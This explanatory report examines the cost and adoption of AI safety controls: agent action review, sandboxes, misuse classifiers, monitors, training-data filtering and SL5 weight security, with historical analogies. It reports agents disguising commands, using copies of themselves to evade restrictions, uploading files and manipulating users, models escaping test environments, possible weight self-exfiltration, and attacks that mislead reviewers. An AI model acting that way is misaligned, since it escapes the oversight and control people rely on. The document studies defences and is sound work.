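Some engineers had wanted the change enough to build it themselves. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, Kai Zhou had made a prototype that sent each pending action to a small model, which approved the routine 90% and passed the rest to a person over Slack. Zhou dropped the project when auto mode appeared, but he still reads the code reviews that Claude writes on his behalf before they go to colleagues. An engineer at the software company Gusto goes back to approving each command when working on live infrastructure. Vorwerck was writing for Anthropic about satisfied customers, so these users aren't typical, but they show that people can use the attention they save to check the few actions where a mistake would do serious harm.

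### Checking only what leaves the sandbox

With OpenAI's Auto-review, released in April 2026, most actions need no approval because they stay inside Codex's sandbox. When an action has to cross the sandbox boundary, Auto-review sends the request to a second Codex agent instead of a person.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, so 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

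If each approval takes a person 30 seconds, manual review of the 720 requests would have taken six hours. The three that reached the user would take 90 seconds. At $60 an hour, the cost of human time would fall from $360 to $1.50. Even at the first section's 4 cents each, the automatic reviews would add only about $29.

The sandbox removes the need for more reviews than the model does, though someone has to maintain its settings. OpenAI's user guide, *Auto-review*, advises people to adjust the sandbox's limits if too many routine actions need review. It recommends narrow exceptions, such as a single testing command, because a broad exception can remove the boundary altogether.

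OpenAI's reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's. It receives the agent's visible messages and tool results, though not its hidden reasoning, and can look up missing facts. This should help it infer what the user wanted. But Anthropic removed the agent's messages and tool results from its reviewer's input as too risky, and OpenAI's testers found cases in which someone could mislead OpenAI's reviewer into approving a command.

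In tests on artificial cases, Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions. It caught 99.3% of attacks that used planted instructions to steal data or run hostile code. That rate was 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and tampering with data, though Trębacz and colleagues consider many of the extra misses too minor to matter.

Anthropic commissioned the one comparison of the two companies' systems under the same attacks. Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios ten times each, with malicious instructions hidden in material the agent would read. With all checks off, 19.03% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Auto-review cut this by about 70%, to 5.83%. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% had succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the checks off, so the result was due almost entirely to the models themselves,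 not auto mode. OpenAI had updated Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

OpenAI acknowledges that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security and doesn't examine what happens inside the sandbox. It also isn't meant to stop a model that is deliberately hiding its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless.

Users have complained about how often Auto-review runs. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a customer reported that it had taken far more turns in a month than the models the customer's company had selected. The dashboard showed 12,092 turns in all, and the customer couldn't tell whether the reviews counted against paid limits. Another user replied that anyone who found the token use too high could loosen the rules or go back to approving actions by hand. The dashboard counted turns, not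 tokens, and a review is probably much shorter than a coding turn. But uncertainty about whether reviews count against paid limits gives people a reason to switch the control off.

### Reviewing the finished code

An agent can write a serious bug without taking any action that either system would block. Somebody still has to read the code, and agents produce far more of it than people can read. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a version of Codex that OpenAI trained to review pull requests. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. At ten minutes each, that would be full-time work for about 2,000 people.

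The reviewer leaves comments that a person then has to read, so OpenAI had to decide when a comment is worth making. Its formula for the value of a comment is

P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

P(correct) is the probability that the comment is right, and C_saved is the cost that a correct comment avoids. C_human verification is the cost of having a person check the comment, and C_false alarm is the further damage if the comment is wrong, such as lost trust in the tool.

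Suppose catching a bug now saves $100, a developer takes five minutes to check a reviewer's comment, which costs $5, and a false alarm does another $20 of damage. The comment is worth making if it has more than a 21% chance of being right. A comment about a spelling mistake that would cost $1 isn't worth making even if it is certainly right, because checking it still costs $5.

OpenAI therefore let the reviewer miss some bugs to keep false alarms down, much as Anthropic did with the second stage of auto mode. A training system can be oversensitive because no person has to read its warnings, but people may ignore a review tool if they stop trusting it.

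The economics of model review also depend on whether checking code takes less computing than writing it. This is plausible, because a model may have to search widely and try several approaches to write a correct change, but needs to find only one fault to reject one. OpenAI tested this by giving the reviewer different amounts of computing and counting how many known bugs it found. The reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs using a small fraction of the tokens that had been spent on writing the code. Extra computing mostly reduced false alarms.

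That test used only bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so it couldn't measure how many bugs nobody had noticed. When the researchers cut the computing budget, performance fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by people. This is a problem because AI-written code is increasingly what needs checking.

Results from everyday use are somewhat reassuring. The reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex's cloud version, and authors change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues worry more about teams that treat a review with no comments as proof that the code is safe.

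### Can a model be trusted to report on itself?

OpenAI also monitors the coding agents its own staff use for signs of misbehaviour. The system covers 99.9% of that traffic, and the rest comes mostly from unusual local setups. When OpenAI described the system, the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model, running at the highest reasoning setting. The monitor receives the whole conversation, including the agent's commands and private reasoning. The most serious cases go to a person within 30 minutes, so the system discovers harm, while Auto-review is meant to prevent it.

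The monitor has caught agents disguising commands, using copies of themselves to get around restrictions, trying to upload files to the public internet, and writing instructions meant to manipulate the user. OpenAI says it has found no real case of sabotage or scheming. Most of the misbehaviour came from agents that were too persistent in trying to finish the task.

A model that started scheming might choose not to report itself. One of the OpenAI researchers behind the system agreed that this is a real concern and that the company needs to measure it. But since the main problem at present is excessive eagerness, the researcher thought the most capable monitor was the best choice on balance. OpenAI also checks each session several times with different monitors, including older models, which are less likely to share a new model's motives. These extra checks add to the cost, and some older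 models, such as GPT-4, cost more per token than their recent successors.

A second critic asked how OpenAI knows that the monitor works. The monitor had flagged everything that employees reported independently, and more, but employees are unlikely to notice an agent that is trying to avoid detection. The researcher replied that current models reason openly enough for a monitor to see them planning to evade it. Testing the monitor against models trained to hide their reasoning was then a high priority for future work.

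## Does a falling cost cause adoption, or do demand and law come first?

MicroVMs, answer screening and model review of agents' actions all spread after engineers made them cheaper. Enclaves also became cheap to use with large models, but they are still optional for most business customers. Even where adoption followed a lower cost, the cost may not have caused it. In the same years, companies were deploying far more agents, and models were becoming dangerous enough that developers wanted filters they might once have skipped. The causes of adoption are easier to separate for older technologies because they have longer histories.

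### Web encryption

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website so that nobody in between can read or alter it. To offer it, a site needs a certificate, a file signed by a certificate authority to confirm that the server belongs to that web address. Site owners used to need extra processor time for HTTPS, money for the certificate, and labour to install and renew it. These requirements shrank at different times.

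The processing work needed for encryption fell first. Most of that work came at the start of a connection, when the server does a slow calculation to agree on keys. A returning visitor can reuse the earlier result. *Performance Analysis of TLS Web Servers* (2002) found that accelerator hardware for this calculation was worthwhile for online shops, where visitors seldom reused earlier results. Sites with more reuse might do better to buy a faster ordinary processor.

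In 2008, HTTPS could still cost too much to deploy. On a mailing list for network operators, the security researcher Steven Bellovin recalled a competent designer who wanted HTTPS but would have had to spend ten times as much on the whole system. Starting each connection took a lot of computation, and because visits to most sites are short, that work served only a few pages. Sam (2008), an engineer who replied, had avoided the problem by decrypting traffic on specialised machines in front of the web servers.

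From 2010, Intel's new processors had built-in encryption instructions. Google made HTTPS the default in Gmail that year and reported that it used less than 1% of the servers' processor time. Cloudflare's *Universal SSL*, written when the company began giving HTTPS to its free customers in 2014, says that the right hardware, software and settings reduce the server cost to almost nothing. Yet at the end of 2015, about three in five page loads were still unencrypted.

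Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, opened to the public in December 2015. Aas, Barnes and colleagues describe it in *Let's Encrypt* as free, open and automated, and the automation probably mattered more than the price. Another authority, StartCom, had given away basic certificates for years, but site owners had to apply for, install and renew them by hand. Let's Encrypt's certificates last only 90 days, so renewing them by hand would be a nuisance, but software does it automatically. Automation also let a hosting company switch on HTTPS for all its customers at once, as WordPress.com did in April 2016.

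Browser makers then pressured the sites that hadn't switched. In January 2017, Chrome and Firefox began warning users about unencrypted pages with password fields. In July 2018, Chrome began labelling every unencrypted page "Not secure".

| Date | What changed | Page loads encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Let's Encrypt opens to the public | 39% |
| August 2016 | | 46% |
| December 2016 | | 49.5% |
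| January 2017 | Browsers start warning about password pages | |
| December 2017 | | about 67% |
| July 2018 | Chrome labels all unencrypted pages | |
| December 2018 | | about 77% |
| About 2021 | | 84% |

Encryption rose by about 11 percentage points in 2016, when certificates were free but browsers gave few warnings. It rose by more than 17 points in 2017, the first year of the new warnings, and by about 10 in 2018. The figures for 2016 come from eWeek and Mozilla, and those for 2017 and 2018 from Firefox's usage data. The first and last figures are in the Linux Foundation's case study *Let's Encrypt*.

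The warnings don't fully explain the rise in encrypted page loads in 2017, because Let's Encrypt was also growing quickly and had more than 20 million active certificates by that January. Let's Encrypt doesn't fully explain the rise in 2016 either, as eWeek cautioned at the time. A few huge sites account for much of the web's traffic, and they could always afford certificates. The encrypted share jumped when one of them switched, but would hardly have changed if a million small blogs had.

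*How to bring HTTPS to the masses*, a study of Let's Encrypt's first year, attributes the earlier delay in adopting HTTPS to technical complexity and adverse economic incentives. A blog's owner paid for encryption, but most of the benefit went to readers, who didn't notice when it was missing. Browser warnings changed the owner's incentives, because doing nothing now risked losing visitors.

But Google could hardly have labelled every unencrypted page in 2010. Most of the web would have carried the label, so people would have learned to ignore it, and owners of small sites would have complained, fairly, about the money and the afternoon of work needed to remove it. Once certificates were free and automatic, browser makers could reasonably insist on encryption, so the falling cost increased adoption partly by letting them put pressure on site owners.

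### Airbags and signed domain names

Car airbags spread under a legal mandate that came before they were cheap. General Motors sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976, then dropped the option. In 1984 the US Department of Transportation estimated that front airbags would add about $320 to the price of a car, or roughly $1,000 in 2026 money. It still ordered manufacturers to phase in some form of automatic protection, starting with 1987 models.

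The order let manufacturers choose the method, and many chose seat belts that fastened themselves, which the department expected to cost about $40. Drivers disliked these belts and often disconnected them. By 1990 demand for airbags had grown and Chrysler was fitting one for the driver in all its American-built cars, but front airbags were not required in every new car until September 1997, under a law Congress passed in 1991. The US road safety agency estimates that front airbags had saved about 50,000 lives by 2017.

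An airbag mainly protects the people who paid for it, yet most buyers didn't want one at the early price. A safety control that mainly protects strangers is harder to sell. The self-fastening belts also show that companies meet a loosely worded rule in the cheapest way it allows.

DNSSEC has been cheap for years but is still rare on most of the web. When someone types a web address, their computer looks up the matching numerical address in a public directory, the domain name system. DNSSEC adds signatures that let the computer detect a forged reply. Operators began signing the top level of the directory in 2010 and .com in 2011. Cloudflare has offered DNSSEC to its customers for free since 2015. In the mid-2020s, only 4 or 5% of .com names used it.

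Domain owners have little reason to adopt DNSSEC, even when it costs nothing to buy. Browsers don't show visitors whether a domain name is signed, and HTTPS already prevents much of the harm from a forged DNS reply. A mistake with the signatures can also take the whole site offline.

The organisation that runs the Dutch .nl directory gives companies that sell .nl names a small yearly discount for each signed name. More than half of .nl names are signed. The discount would be too small to matter to someone with one website, but a company with 100,000 names can sign them all with the same software and collect the discount on each one.

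### Anthropic's expensive filters

Anthropic used its first answer classifiers well before they were cheap. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules the company wrote for itself, requires safeguards suited to a model's capabilities before the model is released. When Anthropic announced the classifiers in February 2025, it hoped they would allow it to release models that, without safeguards, could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. In May it released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers of this kind as a precaution, because it couldn't rule out that the model was that capable. The version that adds about 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for the first generation, arrived the following January.

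Under a rule like this, a developer that doesn't install the filter can't release the model and loses all the profit from it. Suppose a model brings in $200 million and costs $100 million to run. Screening that adds 23.7% to the running cost reduces the profit from $100 million to about $76 million, so the developer would pay for the filter and release the model. It would do the same if the filter cost four times as much, because it would still make about $5 million.

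Cost still influenced which filter Anthropic used, since the company replaced its impractical prototype before release. The present system's low cost also makes the policy easier to keep. Anthropic wrote the policy and can change it, and would have a reason to do so if the safeguard consumed a quarter of the computing budget.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about potentially dangerous biology from a model's training text. They wanted a safeguard for open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model's weights and retrain it to undo the refusals it has learned, and the developer can't screen its answers.

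The filter has two stages. The first searches each document for terms on a list that a language model compiled from about 24,000 biology papers, and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. Nearly 92% of documents in the main training set are kept at this stage. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, then selects which of the rest to discard. This second stage used 0.83% as much computing as training the model. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 H100 GPUs, which would cost less than $9,000 at an assumed $3 an hour for each GPU.

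The percentage overhead should be even lower for a larger model. Training compute grows with both the amount of text and the number of parameters, while filtering compute depends only on the amount of text. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters. A model ten times larger, trained on the same text, would need about ten times the training compute but no more filtering, so the overhead would fall below 0.1%.

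The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, added after training, had withstood less than a tenth as much. But 300 million tokens is small next to the 550 billion in the original training run, so a determined group could train on more.

Some large developers filter their training data. OpenAI said it used filters built for GPT-4o to remove certain material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training text of gpt-oss, its open-weight models released in August 2025. Anthropic published its own filtering experiments that month. Few companies disclose enough about their training data for outsiders to know how common filtering is or how thorough the filters are.

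At this price, a developer that doesn't filter probably has a reason other than cost. A filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, for example through a search tool, so filtering does less for a model that can browse the web. O'Brien and colleagues found that another safeguard helped against this, but none of their defences withstood attackers who both retrained the model and supplied documents.

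Filtering also forces a developer to decide what to remove before training begins. A company can correct a filter on answers in days, but if it discards too much biology text before training, it may have to train again to restore the knowledge. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the word list had flagged, or 8.4% of the main training set. General benchmarks showed no harm from this, but a company that sells to drug researchers may want stronger evidence. The developer of an open-weight model also seldom pays for harm that strangers cause with it, so spending even $9,000 on filtering mostly protects other people.

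### Anthropic's release pause

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also restricted its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

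Computing cost probably didn't cause the pause. If the larger classifier in Anthropic's cascade checked every exchange instead of only the suspicious ones, the overhead would rise to perhaps 18%, still less than the first generation's. The company could also have tried an even larger classifier. It gave up sales instead, which suggests that it couldn't have met its standard with any amount of computing it could readily buy.

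In his statement, Amodei doesn't say whether the classifiers missed too many attacks or raised too many false alarms. Either way, the obstacle was accuracy, so a lower price per token would help only by making better classifiers cheaper to train and test.

Anthropic separately postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose on the news. One day's share price is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that investors always punish a company for waiting.

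### Recruits, customers and courts

Amodei (2026) believes that competition can also spread safety measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them to join. Once a few had done so, he writes, those companies almost always became much more interested in that practice. He has sometimes noticed the same effect with customers and the media.

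This would make a control worth buying even if it never prevented an incident, since skilled AI researchers are scarce and expensive. But Amodei gives no figures and doesn't name the practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much it matters to recruits. He also considers Anthropic's standards far too low, so he doesn't think it would be enough for competitors to match them. Recruits can reward only the practices they hear about, so a public promise will impress them more than a better setting in a monitoring system.

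Customer demand has had clearer effects. Apple and Google used enclaves or similar protection for phone features that send personal data to the cloud, because people wouldn't otherwise trust the cloud with it. Anthropic made model review the default in Claude Code partly because users wanted fewer interruptions. In both cases the control made the product more attractive, but few customers will ask for a filter that stops other customers from building weapons.

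Courts can make companies care about that sort of harm. A fall in the cost of a control can also create a legal duty to use it, as in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another case before Judge Learned Hand. In March 1928, two tugs lost their barges in a gale off New Jersey. They had no working radio receivers, so they had missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but Hand held these owners responsible because adequate sets were available at small cost and a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

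The same argument could apply to AI. If a company's agent destroyed a client's records, the client's lawyer might ask why nobody had checked its actions when a check cost 4 cents. The company would have a better answer if the only available check were a $2 review by a person. On this view, a low price attracts willing buyers and also makes it harder for other companies to justify going without the control.

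Liability works poorly for the largest harms. A company worth $10 billion can't pay for a $1 trillion disaster, so it has no financial reason to care about the last $990 billion. Victims may also be unable to prove which model helped an attacker. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI regulations. He doesn't think liability is enough without regulation, though. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

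### Laws and deadlines

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups their requirements under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Such laws mostly require a company to publish its plans and disclose its failures. Embarrassment over these disclosures can push a company to buy a safety control, but the laws don't usually specify a particular control.

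Congress is considering stronger measures. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the act would include mandatory safety frameworks, outside checks, civil penalties, and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the later discussion draft with two rival bills. All three would create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest in controlling releases, by requiring approval for each advanced model.

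The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Of these proposals, it comes closest to making developers pay for outsiders' losses. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes another House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. None of this is law yet, so it can explain the controls companies have already adopted only if they were preparing for it.

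*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, describes commitments the White House obtained from six companies that signed its September accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX). They agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. The controls are supposed to monitor models' alignment in critical areas and keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies also committed to minimum internal standards for these controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

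Auditors' time isn't getting much cheaper, so if all six companies hire auditors in the same month, politics will be a better explanation than cost. However, Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies' promises to do so are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. The companies also set their own minimum standards, so, like the car makers of the 1980s, they can choose the cheapest way to comply.

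### Four questions for any control

These cases suggest four questions for anyone who wants to know whether cost is what keeps a control out of use.

1. Would companies adopt it if it were free? "Free" has to include labour, delay and false alarms, because a certificate with no price can still take an afternoon to install. If the answer is no, as it was for DNSSEC on most .com names, cheaper technology won't help much.
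2. Has adoption followed past price cuts? The cut and the rise in use should be close together, and it helps to check what else happened at the time. Web encryption was still in the minority five years after the processor cost fell, but spread quickly once certificates became free and automatic.
3. Do richer or more exposed firms already use it? If price is the obstacle, those with the most money or the most to lose should buy first, as banks and online shops did with HTTPS. If even they don't use it, either the price is enormous or something else is wrong.
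4. Does it work well enough at any price? If not, the money should go to research.

The table applies the questions to some of the cases so far. Several of the answers are judgements on thin evidence.

| Control | Adopted if free? | Followed price cuts? | Richer or more exposed users first? | Works well enough? | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS in 2015 | yes | yes, once automated | yes | yes | labour and certificates |
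| Airbags in the 1970s | probably | no large cut yet | luxury cars, later | yes | price and weak demand |
| DNSSEC on .com | mostly no | no | not consistently | yes, for a narrow job | weak demand |
| Filtering of training data | not always | unclear | some large developers | only with other safeguards | doubts about the benefit |
| Misuse classifiers for the newest models | yes | yes | yes | not by Anthropic's standard in November 2026 | accuracy |
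| Enclaves to protect model weights | unclear | not visibly | little public evidence | not against physical attacks | weak demand and physical security |

The third question is probably the most useful for AI, because the leading developers differ less in what they can afford than in what they choose to buy. An overhead of a few per cent wouldn't stop any of them from using a control, so if one uses it and the others don't, their policies, customers or views of the risk must differ. A small company that rents its models has much less money and expertise, and might not be able to use the same control.

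The answers also depend on the threat. Enclaves do well on the third question if the aim is to keep phone users' data private, since Apple and Google already pay for that, but badly if the aim is to stop someone from stealing model weights. The chips are much the same in both cases, though different people want the protection.

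## What would it cost to keep model weights from the most capable thieves?

A developer's answer filters, usage limits and monitoring run on its own servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy of the model weights. The thief can also retrain that copy as freely as an open-weight model. The developer can't take the copy back and may never find out what the thief does with it. Theft is therefore a more complete loss of control than a filter failure, which lets out a few harmful answers.

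A model could also steal its own weights. Johnson reports that in the summer of 2026 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies got out of their testing environments, and that some hacked into real systems while pursuing a task. A model that copied its weights to an outside server would likewise escape its developer's controls.

### RAND's five levels

The usual scale for the security of weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for RAND, an American research organisation. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024) defined five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop. In a summary with the same title, Irregular, one co-author's company, counts 38 distinct ways to attack weights. Nevo and colleagues estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one.

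| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | The same states' top-priority operations |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares the attacker at SL5 to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. Their expertise is years ahead of anything public, and they can use access that a state has built up over decades. The standard is a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists.

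According to *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, developers don't publicly state which security level they have reached, and researchers have sometimes kept weights on their laptops. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists weight security as common to 12 companies' policies, but the promises vary. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for the think tank IFP, Nevo wrote that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Those were the companies' promises in 2025, and their actual security may have been better.

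None of the leading developers appears to have reached SL5. The task force, whose acknowledged contributors include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, still hopes to make it possible by 2028 or 2029.

### What SL5 would involve

Thiergart and colleagues propose two networks, one inside the other, with no connection to the internet. Researchers do most of their work on the outer network. The inner one holds the weights and runs only software that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. The draft calls the inner network a "weight enclave", which here means a set of machines in one building rather than a protected area of a chip. Nobody may write and run code interactively there, so a researcher who spots a bug must have the fix tested and signed before running it.

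Inner networks at different sites can't connect directly either, so large transfers between them have to travel on encrypted drives. This may make it impossible to train one model across several sites. The draft includes a possible workaround, labeled speculative, in which sites could exchange their training updates once a day by courier.

Staff fall into five levels of trust. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times. Two people must also approve critical operations on the weights. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes 8.4 full-time staff, which costs about $2.5 million a year for each site if each person costs $300,000. Finding suitable people may be harder than paying them, since the vetting includes interviews with candidates and their references, and the job brings intensive monitoring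 and restrictions after they leave. A private company can't investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting could ever be enough against a state.

The buildings would meet American rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. The rules require radio shielding, alarms and interlocking doors that admit only authorised people, and forbid windows unless a safety code requires one. The draft also bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls from the protected areas.

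Today's GPU enclaves fall short of SL5, partly because they rely on the CPU and don't protect against physical attacks. The draft calls for AI chips that can shut out the host computer on their own and resist tampering wherever data sits unencrypted. Current chips also can't stop an attacker from combining permitted operations to steal the weights. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, shows how a chip could do without the CPU's protection. But new security features take years to reach a commercial chip, and AI companies have to ask for them while the manufacturer is still planning the chip.

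The main drawback may be slower research. *Implications of the AI security gap*, an essay on LessWrong, describes how this could happen. Researchers might not be able to take large results out of an experiment, because the data could reveal too much about the weights. This would especially hamper people who study how models work internally. Staff would have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with and would see fewer results from other teams. They might also be unable to use the newest models freely in their own work, which would hold them back more as models become better researchers.

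### The published estimates

Nevo's proposal puts the cost of full-scale SL5 data centres at "tens of billions" of dollars. That covers building whole facilities, not just securing them, and a large AI data centre costs billions even without special protection. There seems to be no published figure for the extra cost of SL5 security.

The time estimates are firmer. The task force's target of 2028 or 2029 depends on starting work on the buildings, chips and staff training now. The task force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, once that work is complete. There seems to be no published estimate of lost productivity, only lists of ways research would suffer.

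For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank possible projects. Hardware enclaves came fourth for importance, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights came eighth. But the six projects the leaders rated most cost-effective were cheaper measures that involved no new hardware, such as shared guidance, better specifications for security tests, and incident response plans. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security testing and could profit from some of the recommendations.

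### Limiting what leaves the building

One part of SL5 needs no new building or chip. Weights are very large, and a thief who steals them over a network has to move them, which takes at least

time = size of the weights / rate at which data can leave

A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte. Copying it out would take about 17 minutes at 1 gigabyte per second, or 11.6 days at 1 megabyte per second.

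A developer can therefore slow a thief down without knowing how the thief got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) makes the same point using the total amount of data instead of the transfer rate: if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes from it. In the SL5 draft, hardware enforces the limit, so it holds even if the thief controls the software and nobody has noticed the attack.

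Any limit on outbound data must also leave room for the model's answers. At about four bytes a token, 1 megabyte per second is enough for 250,000 tokens a second, or 5,000 agents each writing 50 tokens a second, which would be ample for many research teams. A popular chatbot that wrote 10 million tokens a second would need 40 megabytes per second, and at that rate a thief could copy out a terabyte of weights in about seven hours.

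Compression helps the defender because text shrinks much more than weights do. If the chatbot's text shrank to a tenth of its size, the limit could drop to 4 megabytes per second, and the theft would take nearly three days. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests a stricter arrangement, in which a weaker model writes the full text for the user and the most capable model only answers the weaker model's questions, within a tight data limit.

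Anthropic already limits outgoing data, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). It adopted the limits, along with other safeguards, when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

A limit on the rate mainly gives the developer time to notice a theft. If nobody notices for 11.6 days, the thief has the weights. To blend in with ordinary traffic, a patient thief could use only a tenth of the allowance. The theft would then take 116 days, but a four-month-old frontier model is still worth stealing. As a further precaution, the 2025 paper recommends letting a message out only if it answers an incoming request. An insider would then need an accomplice outside to send requests, and the developer could try to identify that person.

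Some thefts don't depend on the network. An insider might carry a drive out, which is why the SL5 draft also requires guards and escorts. A rival might collect a model's answers and train an imitation on them. An intruder might alter the weights so that the model misbehaves later, rather than copy them.

The methods used to build a model are even harder to contain than its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that an outsider can learn some of them from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Any practical data limit would let through a method that fits in a few sentences.

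### Anthropic's six weeks

Security has required time as well as money at Anthropic, which postponed its next model. The company moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November 2026 to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the next generation would need a higher standard of alignment and security "than we had at that time". Amodei added that no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision.

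Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It had already moved dozens. It may extend the pretraining delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

A six-week delay probably sets research back by less than six weeks, because smaller-scale research continues and Amodei expects it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a model's median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. That estimate doesn't include lost sales. If the new model reaches customers a month late, Anthropic loses a month of revenue from it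 even if its research hardly slows.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pretraining and been due to use its computers for later stages. Outsiders can't easily tell, but Johnson reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR and two other organisations access similar to an employee's, so they may be able to find out.

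### Why one company might refuse to pay

SL5 would slow research every day, not for six weeks. A company that slows down while its rivals don't will lose its lead after

lead / slowdown

A developer with a three-month lead would lose it after 30 months if its work slowed by 10%, or after 10 months if it slowed by 30%. Leads among American developers are seldom much longer than three months, so any of them would find a 30% slowdown hard to accept.

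The company also wouldn't receive most of the benefit. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden flaw in a model for use in wartime. The flaw doesn't hurt the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has little commercial reason to look for it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. In an article from Stanford GSB (2026), the economist Jones calls the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does what is best for itself and all end up worse off.

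A company does have one strong reason of its own to protect its weights. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and a state that stole an American model could close that gap immediately. That justifies paying for some security, but it may not justify paying for anything close to SL5.

If a law slowed every American developer by 10%, none would fall behind the others. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei wants the government to block training or deployment above certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match. Chinese developers wouldn't have to obey an American law, but by the same formula a nine-month American lead would last seven and a half years at a 10% slowdown, and two and a half years at 30%. Whether the country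 could adopt SL5 and stay ahead therefore depends heavily on the size of the slowdown, which nobody seems to have measured.

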